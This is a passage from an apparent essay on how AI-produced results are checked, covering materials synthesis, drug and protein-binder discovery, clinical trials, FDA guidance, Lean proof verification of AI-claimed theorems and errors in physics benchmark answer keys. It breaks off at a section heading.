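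Szymanski and Bartel then used CHGNet to discard compounds it predicted to be unstable before running DFT. This raised the share of stable compounds to 15.2 per cent for ion exchange and 22.4 per cent for FTCP, but the share stayed below 9 per cent for MatterGen and CDVAE. CHGNet's average error was 0.047 electronvolts per atom on compounds from ion exchange and about 0.155 on those from MatterGen and CDVAE, probably because the MatterGen and CDVAE compounds were less like its training data. Newer models are much more accurate than CHGNet on Matbench Discovery and might filter better, though perhaps not for unusual structures.

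### Synthesis campaigns that report their failures

Few research groups publish a full list of attempts, but *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) does. It lists the results of trying to make 34 predicted three-element compounds by arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the ingredients together. Most did not form the predicted structure. The products were disordered variants or mixtures of several compounds, the same two problems that critics had found at A-Lab. Another method might have made some of the missing compounds, so the failures don't prove that those compounds cannot exist.

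In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), researchers chose targets that a model rated as especially easy to make, and characterised 16 samples. Seven (44 per cent) contained the target, two contained the right elements in a different crystal structure, and seven were failures. Including the two alternative structures raises the hit rate to 56 per cent.

The number of new compounds was much smaller. Three of the nine successes were nearly identical to crystals that the Materials Project already listed as made, so they were effectively in the training data. Three others had similar structures in the ICSD, although the Materials Project wrongly listed them as theoretical. This left three with no reported structure in the ICSD. One of those made up only 3.3 per cent of its sample, and an earlier paper had reported making another. So at most one of the 16 attempts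 produced a substantial amount of a previously unreported compound.

If the researchers had stopped checking after diffraction, they would have reported nine successes. They found the overlaps by searching more than one database and reading the literature. Such searches are slow, and databases of measured crystals also contain errors. IUCr's *Duplicate dilemma* discusses near-duplicates among experimental structures, and Juelsholt found a tantalum chromium oxide that the Materials Project wrongly listed as experimentally verified.

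### When the checks face unfamiliar material

Identification and novelty checks can themselves fail out of distribution. Rietveld refinement needs a proposed structure to start from. If a reaction produces a crystal that nobody has predicted or described, the correct structure is not among the options, and the software may accept the closest one. A novelty search can make the opposite error and miss a known compound if the new description differs enough from the old one. In both cases, the software can return a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong.

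A more advanced AI may make fewer of these errors, but its checks aren't independent if it learned from the same databases. A model trained only on ordered crystals is unlikely to detect that a real sample is disordered. A chemist can look for evidence that doesn't rely on those databases, such as the extra diffraction peaks that an ordered arrangement often produces. If the elements scatter X-rays too similarly to be told apart, neutron diffraction may distinguish them, because neutrons scatter from nuclei while X-rays scatter from electrons.

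Another test is to measure the sample's elemental composition. Leeman and colleagues note that many chemical societies require this measurement for new compounds, but most methods give an average over the whole sample, and a mixture of two known compounds can have exactly the same average composition as the predicted one. The chemist therefore needs a nearly pure sample. Making one is often the hardest part of the work, and A-Lab counted syntheses as successes without requiring it.

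## Drug and protein discovery: from a binding test to a clinical trial

Showing that a molecule is a useful drug takes much longer than settling whether a predicted crystal exists, which a chemist can usually do with a pure sample. This is because the molecule has to attach to the right protein, change how cells behave, and help patients more than it harms them. No single experiment can show all of this, so developers run a sequence of tests, starting with the cheapest, and drop most candidates along the way.

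### What each test asks

| Test | Question | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Does the molecule attach to its target protein, and how tightly? | Varies widely |
| Cells | Does attaching to the target change what living cells do? | Varies widely |
| Animals | Does the molecule reach the right tissue and work there, and what dose is harmful? | Varies widely |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | Is it safe in people, and at what dose? | About 70% |
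| Phase 2 (at most a few hundred patients) | Are there signs of benefit, and which side effects appear? | About 33% |
| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | Do patients do better on it than on a placebo or an existing treatment, and do rarer harms appear? | About 25–30% |

The figures for the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and cover drugs in general. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces them. Multiplied together, they imply that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

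Success in one test is only weak evidence of success in the next, because each test measures something the earlier ones left out. A molecule can bind to a protein without changing what the protein does. It can also block the protein completely and still fail as a treatment because the protein doesn't drive the disease. The British company BenevolentAI used AI to choose a family of receptors called Trk as a target for eczema, then developed a cream that blocks them. In a phase 2a trial that reported in 2023, the cream was safe but did not relieve the eczema. A drug that animals tolerate can also harm people. In 2006, the antibody TGN1412 made six volunteers in London critically ill at a dose 500 times smaller than one that animals had tolerated.

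The candidates at each stage have also passed the earlier ones. By the time a clinical trial starts, developers have dropped the molecules whose flaws showed up in cells or animals, so most of the remaining failures come from flaws that those tests can't detect.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can take almost no effort. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI can propose thousands of molecules overnight, but it gets very few test results back.

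### Predicted structures far from the training data

Before testing anything, many teams predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in its protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predict the shape of both together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Chemists call the ligand's position and shape its pose, and use the pose to decide which parts of the molecule to change.

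Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four of these models on Runs N' Poses, their benchmark of 2,600 structures released after the models' training cutoff. A pose counted as correct if its atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions and it reproduced the contacts between ligand and protein. For each structure, they found the most similar training example and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The score is the share of the binding pocket that the two structures have in common, multiplied by how closely their ligands overlap inside it.

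All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports that on a low-similarity subset of the benchmark, AlphaFold 3 got 28.9 per cent of the poses right, ESMFold2 27.8 per cent and Protenix 21.1 per cent. Averages over the whole benchmark are much higher. *Pearl* (2025), which presents a newer model, reports 74.4 per cent for AlphaFold 3 and 85.2 per cent for Pearl, though it counts the best of five attempts per structure. The averages are high partly because splitting the data by date left most of the test familiar. Every structure is newer than the training data, but three quarters of the ligands have a similarity above 50.

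The models generally found the right pocket and predicted the protein's shape well, but put the ligand in the wrong pose. To check whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the true shape of each protein. It did about equally well at every level of similarity. They also tried copying the ligand's pose from the closest training example, a version of the nearest-neighbour baseline used for materials. On familiar cases, this came close to AlphaFold 3, which suggests that AlphaFold 3's success on those cases involves a good deal of recall. Copying isn't a usable prediction method, however, because finding the closest example required the true structure.

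Adding data of the same sort did not help much. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more database entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1, so more of the test cases resembled its training data. But at a given level of similarity to that data, Boltz-2 was not noticeably more accurate than Boltz-1.

One newer system seems to have made real progress. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced that its system IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the figures as 50 per cent for IsoDDE and 23.3 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Half of IsoDDE's predictions were therefore still wrong, and outsiders can't check the claim because the system is secret. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel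 at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls it a major advance but adds that "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda points out that Isomorphic had sought access to companies' private structures, so nobody outside knows how much such data contributed. The benchmark measures similarity to public structures, so a case it counts as unfamiliar could still resemble a private one.

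Other newer models have made smaller gains on unfamiliar cases. *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, by Walters, notes that Pearl's accuracy also drops significantly as similarity to the training data falls. Walters also tested Boltz-2 on ligands that bind away from a protein's main pocket, and it put most of them in the main pocket anyway. Jang and colleagues combined the internal representations of four models, which raised Protenix's success rate on antibodies from 46 to 56 per cent. On the low-similarity ligands, Protenix improved only from 21.1 to 25.6 per cent and ESMFold2 gained about one percentage point, perhaps because the models have the same gaps.

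### Unfamiliar molecules in a familiar pocket

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much more favourable result. The team used structures of 551 ligands bound to one coronavirus protein, which they had measured but not published. On the 489 with good enough data, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each got roughly 70 per cent of the poses right, Boltz-2 got 53 per cent and an older docking program got 40 per cent. Many of the ligands were chemically unlike anything in the training data, but AlphaFold 3's errors were not noticeably larger for these.

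This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, but that study measured similarity by how ligands sit in their pockets, while Kim and colleagues measured it by the ligands' chemical structures. All 551 ligands bind in the same pocket, and many touch the same few parts of it. Up to 326 structures of this protein with ligands were public before the models' cutoffs. A ligand with a new chemical structure can therefore have a familiar pose. *MIRAGE* (2026) found a related pattern in predictions of how tightly ligands bind, where accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar, not on whether the ligand was.

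The models did badly on unusual changes in the protein itself. In 20 of the structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these. It predicted 4 of the 19 cases in which the protein's backbone had twisted, and wrongly predicted a twist in 8 others. A team could reasonably use these predictions to check whether a new ligand fits the usual pocket, but the predictions would be unreliable for ligands that reshape the pocket.

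### Agreement between repeated predictions

Co-folding models can produce many predicted poses for the same protein and ligand by starting from different random values. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, examined sets of 25 poses from seven models. When a set contained both right and wrong poses, the pose with the highest confidence score was right 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for a pose picked at random. In about three quarters of the sets, either all 25 poses were right or all were wrong, so the choice of pose made no difference.

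Agreement between poses was more informative. When all 25 poses lay within half an ångström of each other, 93 per cent of them were correct. Broster and colleagues turned agreement into a score. Given one case where the model's top choice was right and one where it was wrong, this score ranked the right one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the model's own confidence.

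Poses can agree with each other and still be wrong, as happened with the carbon models discussed earlier. About 7 per cent of the poses in the tightest sets were wrong. Most of the benchmark also resembles the training data, so fewer than 93 per cent may be right for a new kind of pocket.

A correct pose doesn't show that a molecule binds, either. Kim and colleagues also evaluated AlphaFold 3 on hundreds of molecules that earlier screening campaigns had tested against three other proteins. Its confidence scores distinguished real binders from false leads less well than ordinary docking scores did.

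### Claude's protein binders

Some drugs are proteins, and AI systems can now design small proteins, called binders, to attach to a chosen target. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a large prospective test from August 2026. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 targets, a cloud computing budget and a 16,000-word protocol. They chose where on each target the binders should attach and ran open-source design programs. They returned 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign, and nobody changed the designs or the ranking.

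Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured binding without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. One target clumped together and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs tested against the other 15 targets, 354 (27 per cent) bound, and 14 targets had at least one binder. Among the designs ranked first, 49 per cent bound.

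This is strong evidence of binding. The report covers every design, including the failures, and the two laboratories used different methods and agreed on 89 per cent of the designs that both measured. Anthropic wrote the rule for combining the laboratories' results after both had reported, which is a weakness, but the rule made little difference because Adaptyv alone had classified 336 designs as binders. Some designs were variants of the same backbone, so they weren't independent trials. Counting only the best-ranked design from each backbone gives 200 binders out of 809, or 25 per cent.

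The comparison with other methods is weaker, because hit rates depend heavily on the target and no human experts worked on the same targets with the same budget. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15 per cent as the typical hit rate in such campaigns, but *Latent-X* (2025) reports 10 to 64 per cent for similar small proteins. Claude's own rates ranged from 80 per cent on one target to zero on another.

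The best available comparison is with six open competitions that Adaptyv had run on the same targets.

| Target | Claude | Competition entries |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 | 36 of 94 |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 | 9 of 245 |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 | 69 of 666 |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 | 6 of 100 |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 | 20 of 284 |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 | 1 of 106 |

Of Claude's 450 designs for these targets, 144 bound, compared with the roughly 57 expected at the competition entries' success rate. The difference is large, but the entrants included non-experts, and Claude's reading list included results from four of the six competitions. Adaptyv Bio writes that Claude beat the hit rate of every competition, and that its rate on 15-PGDH was more than three times the competition's. The 15-PGDH comparison rests on one binder from Claude and one from the competition. Shanehsazzadeh found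 no significant difference on 15-PGDH or EGFR.

For RBX1, Anthropic also had Adaptyv remake the winning competition entry and measure it alongside Claude's designs. Laboratories express binding strength as the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a lower number means tighter binding. Claude's best design measured 3.9 nanomolar, and the competition winner measured 45 nanomolar. Measuring the designs together avoids differences between experiments, but the comparison covers only one target and the best design from each side.

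### How familiar the targets were

Claude's designs were new, in that 98 per cent of them shared less than 30 per cent of their sequence with any protein in the main public database of structures. But the targets were mostly familiar, which Shanehsazzadeh lists as a limitation. Google DeepMind (2024) had already reported binders for five of them, including TrkA and BHRF1, with a hit rate of 88 per cent on BHRF1. For ten targets, researchers knew where a natural partner attaches, and for eight of those Claude aimed at least 91 per cent of its designs at that site. This is a sensible strategy, but it can't be used for a protein with no known partner.

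TNFα, the target of several arthritis drugs, is a partial exception. Several earlier design efforts had reported no binders to it, but 12 of Claude's 150 designs bound. All 12 came from Opus 4.8, and none of Mythos Preview's 60 designs bound, although Mythos Preview did better overall. With so few campaigns, the difference may be due to chance or to the design tools each model chose.

Confidence scores helped to pick better designs within a target, but they couldn't reliably predict which targets would fail. None of 90 designs bound a bacterial protein called MBP, though by the rule of three the true hit rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Only 3 of 90 bound BBF-14, a designed protein with no evolutionary history. The designs for these two targets and for 15-PGDH had typical confidence scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 60 per cent of designs bound.

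Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, was tested on less familiar targets. According to *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, its developers chose 52 proteins for which the public database contained no bound antibody or nanobody (a small antibody fragment). They tested about 20 designs for each protein, and 16 per cent of the designs bound. Half of the targets had at least one design that bound. If every design had the same 16 per cent chance, 97 per cent of the targets should have had one. The successes were therefore concentrated on some of the targets, and the average success rate is a poor guide to the chances on a new target.

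A protein with no known antibody may still be familiar, because the database may contain its structure, the structures of close relatives, or the protein attached to its natural partners. Chai-2's developers claim a hundredfold improvement over earlier methods' results, but that comparison doesn't include a second set of designs for the same 52 proteins.

*BoltzGen* (Stärk, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, with nine targets that had little similarity to any protein whose structure had been solved with a partner attached. With at most 15 designs per target, the researchers found nanomolar binders for six. This is good evidence that design can work beyond the known examples, but with only nine targets, the true success rate could be from about 30 to 93 per cent.

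Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports very tight binders from a later model, Mythos 5.1, again measured by outside laboratories. Tighter binding is stronger evidence that a protein binds its target, but it doesn't show that the protein changes what the target does. In the August study, nobody tested whether any of the 354 binders did so, or measured the structure of a binder attached to its target. Moving to animal tests could also be difficult. Of 36 binders to the human version of the cancer target PD-L1, only two also bound the mouse version, both weakly, so researchers could learn almost nothing about the other 34 from an experiment in ordinary mice.

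### Rentosertib in patients

The best-known clinical test of an AI-designed drug is that of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu, Ren and colleagues report a phase 2a trial that mainly tested the drug's safety. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. Depending on the dosing schedule, 72 to 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

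The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it is real, but the published uncertainties for the two groups imply a 95 per cent interval for the difference from slightly below zero to about 245 millilitres.

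The 60-milligram group was also the best of three, so the selection effect probably makes its result look somewhat too good. If the true benefit is half as large as the one measured, and patients vary as much as they did in this trial, a new trial would need about 190 patients in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is a good reason to run that trial, but it doesn't yet show that rentosertib works.

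### Success rates and the "AI-discovered" label

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues counted the trials that AI-focused companies had completed by the end of 2023. Twenty-one of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 (88 per cent), and 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2.

The phase 1 success rate looks better than the FDA's general figure of 70 per cent. If each AI-discovered drug had a 70 per cent chance of success, 21 or more out of 24 would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. AI may well help chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, but companies may also have chosen well-studied targets for their first drugs, which would raise the success rate whoever designed the molecules. Phase 2 is the first test of whether a drug seems to work. Four successes out of ten in that phase is no evidence of an advantage, because drugs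 with the general success rate of 33 per cent would do at least that well 43 per cent of the time.

These numbers depend on what counts as an AI-discovered drug. AI can choose the target, design the molecule, predict its side effects, or suggest a new disease for an existing drug, and there is no agreed minimum for how much AI must contribute. AIAIAI.FYI reports that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. But the company Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed. Rentosertib fits the description better, but the clinical evidence for it is weaker.

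A loose label also makes it easy for a company to count selectively, by crediting AI for a drug that succeeds and describing one that fails as the product of ordinary chemistry. To prevent this, an analyst would have to classify every drug before its trial results are known, just as researchers running a sound prospective test define a hit in advance.

### Judging a model for one stated use

The FDA can approve zasocitinib without settling this argument. It has to decide whether the drug is safe and effective in patients, and a randomised trial tests that in the same way whether the molecule came from a neural network, a chemist or a plant. The trial is an independent check on the design program, because an error in the program cannot make patients on the drug recover faster than patients on placebo.

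The position changes when a model's output becomes part of the evidence. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on this, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It leaves out the use of AI to discover drugs. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and asks companies to go through seven steps:

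1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will be used with it.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
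7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The guidance illustrates this with two examples. In one, a model alone decides which patients can safely go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because a mistake could kill someone and nothing else would catch it. In the other, a model checks how much liquid a factory puts into each vial. A wrong dose could also be serious, but the factory separately measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model needs less supporting evidence.

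Approval for one use doesn't carry over to others. In December 2025 the FDA accepted its first AI tool for use across drug trials, a program called AIM-NASH that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease. The pathologist still makes the final decision. A company that wanted the program to score biopsies by itself, or for another disease, would need new evidence. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, one of which is a clear context of use. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, even when final, but a company that ignores it puts its application at considerable risk.

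A trial, too, has a limited range. It tests one drug only at certain doses, in certain patients and for a certain time, and its success is weak evidence about the next molecule from the same model. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib passed its trials and went on sale in 1999, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

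## Results that can be checked without trusting their author

A clinical trial takes years and covers one drug. Some other results can be checked quickly and independently, and the check works equally well no matter how unusual the result is. Laboratory measurement only partly meets this standard, because an unfamiliar crystal can be harder to identify than a familiar one.

Factorisation is the simplest example. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

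2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

These factors were hard to find, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying, and that check would be just as good if Cole had guessed them. Multiplying doesn't show that the two factors are prime.

Users can also test a program by running it, but this shows only that it works on the inputs they tried. For other inputs, they need either the rule of three or a proof.

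One way to check an attack on a cryptographic system is to run it. If someone claims to be able to forge digital signatures, a sceptic can supply a message and see whether the forged signature passes the ordinary verification program. A success confirms the claim, but a failure doesn't show that the system is safe, since a better attack may exist. Some attacks can't be run. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, an attack that Anthropic announced in November 2026 would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Checking whether it would work therefore depends on a proof.

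### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps they consider obvious. A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results with formal proofs. Lean, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use, is a programming language for writing such proofs.

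The statement 2 + 2 = 4 shows how it works. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S, meaning "the next number", so 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules, a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof is then

2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. An AI can search for the steps by any method, because the kernel's check uses only the finished proof.

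The kernel also rejects proofs with gaps that human readers tend to overlook. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a well-known argument that needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. For k = 3, this is false when n is from 2 to 9, so a Lean proof has to handle short inputs separately.

A Lean file can appear to prove more than it does. Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted* that the placeholder "sorry" closes any unfinished proof. Authors can also add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mintpath's package *p-neq-np-lean* is labeled "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP" but adds two axioms. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The question is still open, so the label is not enough to show that the result has been proved.

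In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents small Lean files that seem to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Listing each theorem's axioms exposed the files that used a placeholder or an extra axiom, and rerunning the kernel exposed one that had bypassed it. Three files with misleading definitions passed every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel, and could be caught only by reading the definitions.

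The kernel can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent one that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. A second kernel reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to pass both. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls belief in Lean-checked results "basically an appeal to authority". This is true for most people, but the authority is a program that anyone can rerun and other programmers can rewrite independently.

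### What Lean established about VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows of a small table are a, b and c, d, then

determinant = ad − bc and permanent = ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent of a table with n rows each combine n! products, far too many to calculate one by one when n is large. The determinant can still be computed in polynomially many steps, meaning no more than about n^k for some fixed k. Valiant conjectured that the permanent can't be computed in polynomially many steps using only additions and multiplications.

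Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) defines VP as the class of polynomial families with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree that can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over all ways of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1. The permanent is in VNP, so proving that it is not in VP shows that the two classes differ.

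Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

steps for large n, where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds any fixed k. It grows very slowly, however. For (log n)^(1/3) to reach 10, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a slightly lower bound from OpenAI, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

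*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof has about 73,000 lines and that no mathematician had checked the accompanying 70-page paper. Lean established that the formal statement follows from its axioms. Aaronson considers this check much stricter than what journals normally require, and he is right about the logic. But Lean's kernel did not check the paper's prose, or whether the formal definitions of VP and VNP match Valiant's. If the formal definition had forbidden a computation to reuse its intermediate results, the theorem would have been weaker, and the kernel would still have accepted the proof.

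Small details in the formal statement matter. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. The title of Anthropic's paper claims the result for every number system of the relevant kind. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that systems where 1 + 1 = 0 need a different polynomial. A reader would have to check that the formal statement doesn't use the permanent for those systems.

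### What people still have to judge

Reading a statement takes far less time than reading its proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 20 months. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it. For an OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that this means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

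Claims about what Lean has verified can be false if no one checks that the theorem proved in Lean is the one announced. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Both told the journal *Science* that Lean had verified their results. But Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Lean's kernel checked that proof correctly, but the rest of OpenAI's claim depended on the argument in prose.

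In Anthropic's case, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the same models reviewed the Lean code. This can catch slips, but it isn't an independent check, because instances of the same model may all misread a definition in the same way.

A mismatch between the formal and prose proofs is less serious than a mismatch between the formal and prose statements of the theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) cites three researchers who argue that one of the Lean formalisations does not match the prose proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, and only the prose proof may be wrong.

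One remedy is to fix the statement to be proved before the AI starts. On a public leaderboard run by Lean, people review each problem before adding it, and a program checks the submitted solutions. This prevents an author from adjusting the claim to fit the proof, as fixing predictions in advance does in an experiment. Another remedy is to test the definitions on known facts, for example by proving that the determinant belongs to the formal version of VP. Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and adds that nobody had done so systematically for the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45 per cent of those papers came with Lean code. OpenAI retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

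Even a faithful formal statement may describe the world poorly. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if it takes polynomially many steps, but a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice. A proof that an encryption scheme is secure covers only the attackers its definitions allow for, and these may not include someone who measures the power consumption of the device running it. Any formal proof that an AI system is safe would have the same limitation.

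People also have to judge whether a result matters. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result in computational complexity so far in 2026, but explained that it does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers may be much more powerful than calculations restricted to addition and multiplication. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose only from 95 to 96 per cent.

### When the answer key is wrong

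Physicists can't yet put most of their calculations through a proof checker, so tests of AI in physics usually compare its answers with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Most have numerical answers that are hard to guess, such as the time at which a certain property of a model black hole changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human help, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web access it got 46.

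Astra scored lower in the first round of grading. When Chandra and colleagues took the apparent errors back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in several of the experts' solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The experts' answers, which served as the ground truth, were also fallible. If an answer key has five mistakes in 50 problems, a perfect model scores 90 per cent, and a model that reproduces the mistakes scores higher. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also found broken evaluations when experts regraded leading physics benchmarks.

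Re-examining only the disagreements can't reveal a mistake that the model and the expert both made. Two unrelated mistakes would hardly ever give the same number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a shared mistake is possible. A right answer also doesn't guarantee a sound argument. On some of the 75 quantum field theory problems in *QFT-Bench*, introduced in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), models reached correct answers by reasoning that did not support them.

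### Is checking easier than producing?

People who hope to rely on AI research often argue that checking a result is easier than producing it. For some problems this is demonstrably true. Suppose an AI multiplies two large n-by-n tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the product C. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. The checker picks a random column r of n zeros and ones and tests whether

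A(Br) = Cr.

The test takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. The entry of Dr in the same row is d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ, and at most one of the two possible values of rⱼ makes this sum zero. The test therefore misses the error at most half the time, and 20 repetitions miss it less than once in a million. The checker must choose r after seeing C, since an author who knew r in advance could design a wrong C that passes.

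Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the number of steps needed to produce C grows as about n^2.25 and cannot grow more slowly. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, so a reviewer who judged the proof by its plausibility might well have rejected it.

One proposed solution to a logic puzzle is easy to check, but if an AI reports that the puzzle has exactly 4,817,203 solutions, there is no known quick way to confirm that count from the number alone. Computing the permanent of a matrix is as hard as this kind of counting.

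Checking can also be harder when the result is a proof in prose. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours for each of their October results, according to Friedman. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, said its solution read like something by "someone who's on psychedelics". That solution came with a Lean proof, so people could trust the theorem long before they understood the proof. To check the papers without Lean code, they had to read the argument.

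This difficulty is older than AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a manuscript but then could not explain its main idea. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted their authors and readers instead.

### Duede's argument about opaque models

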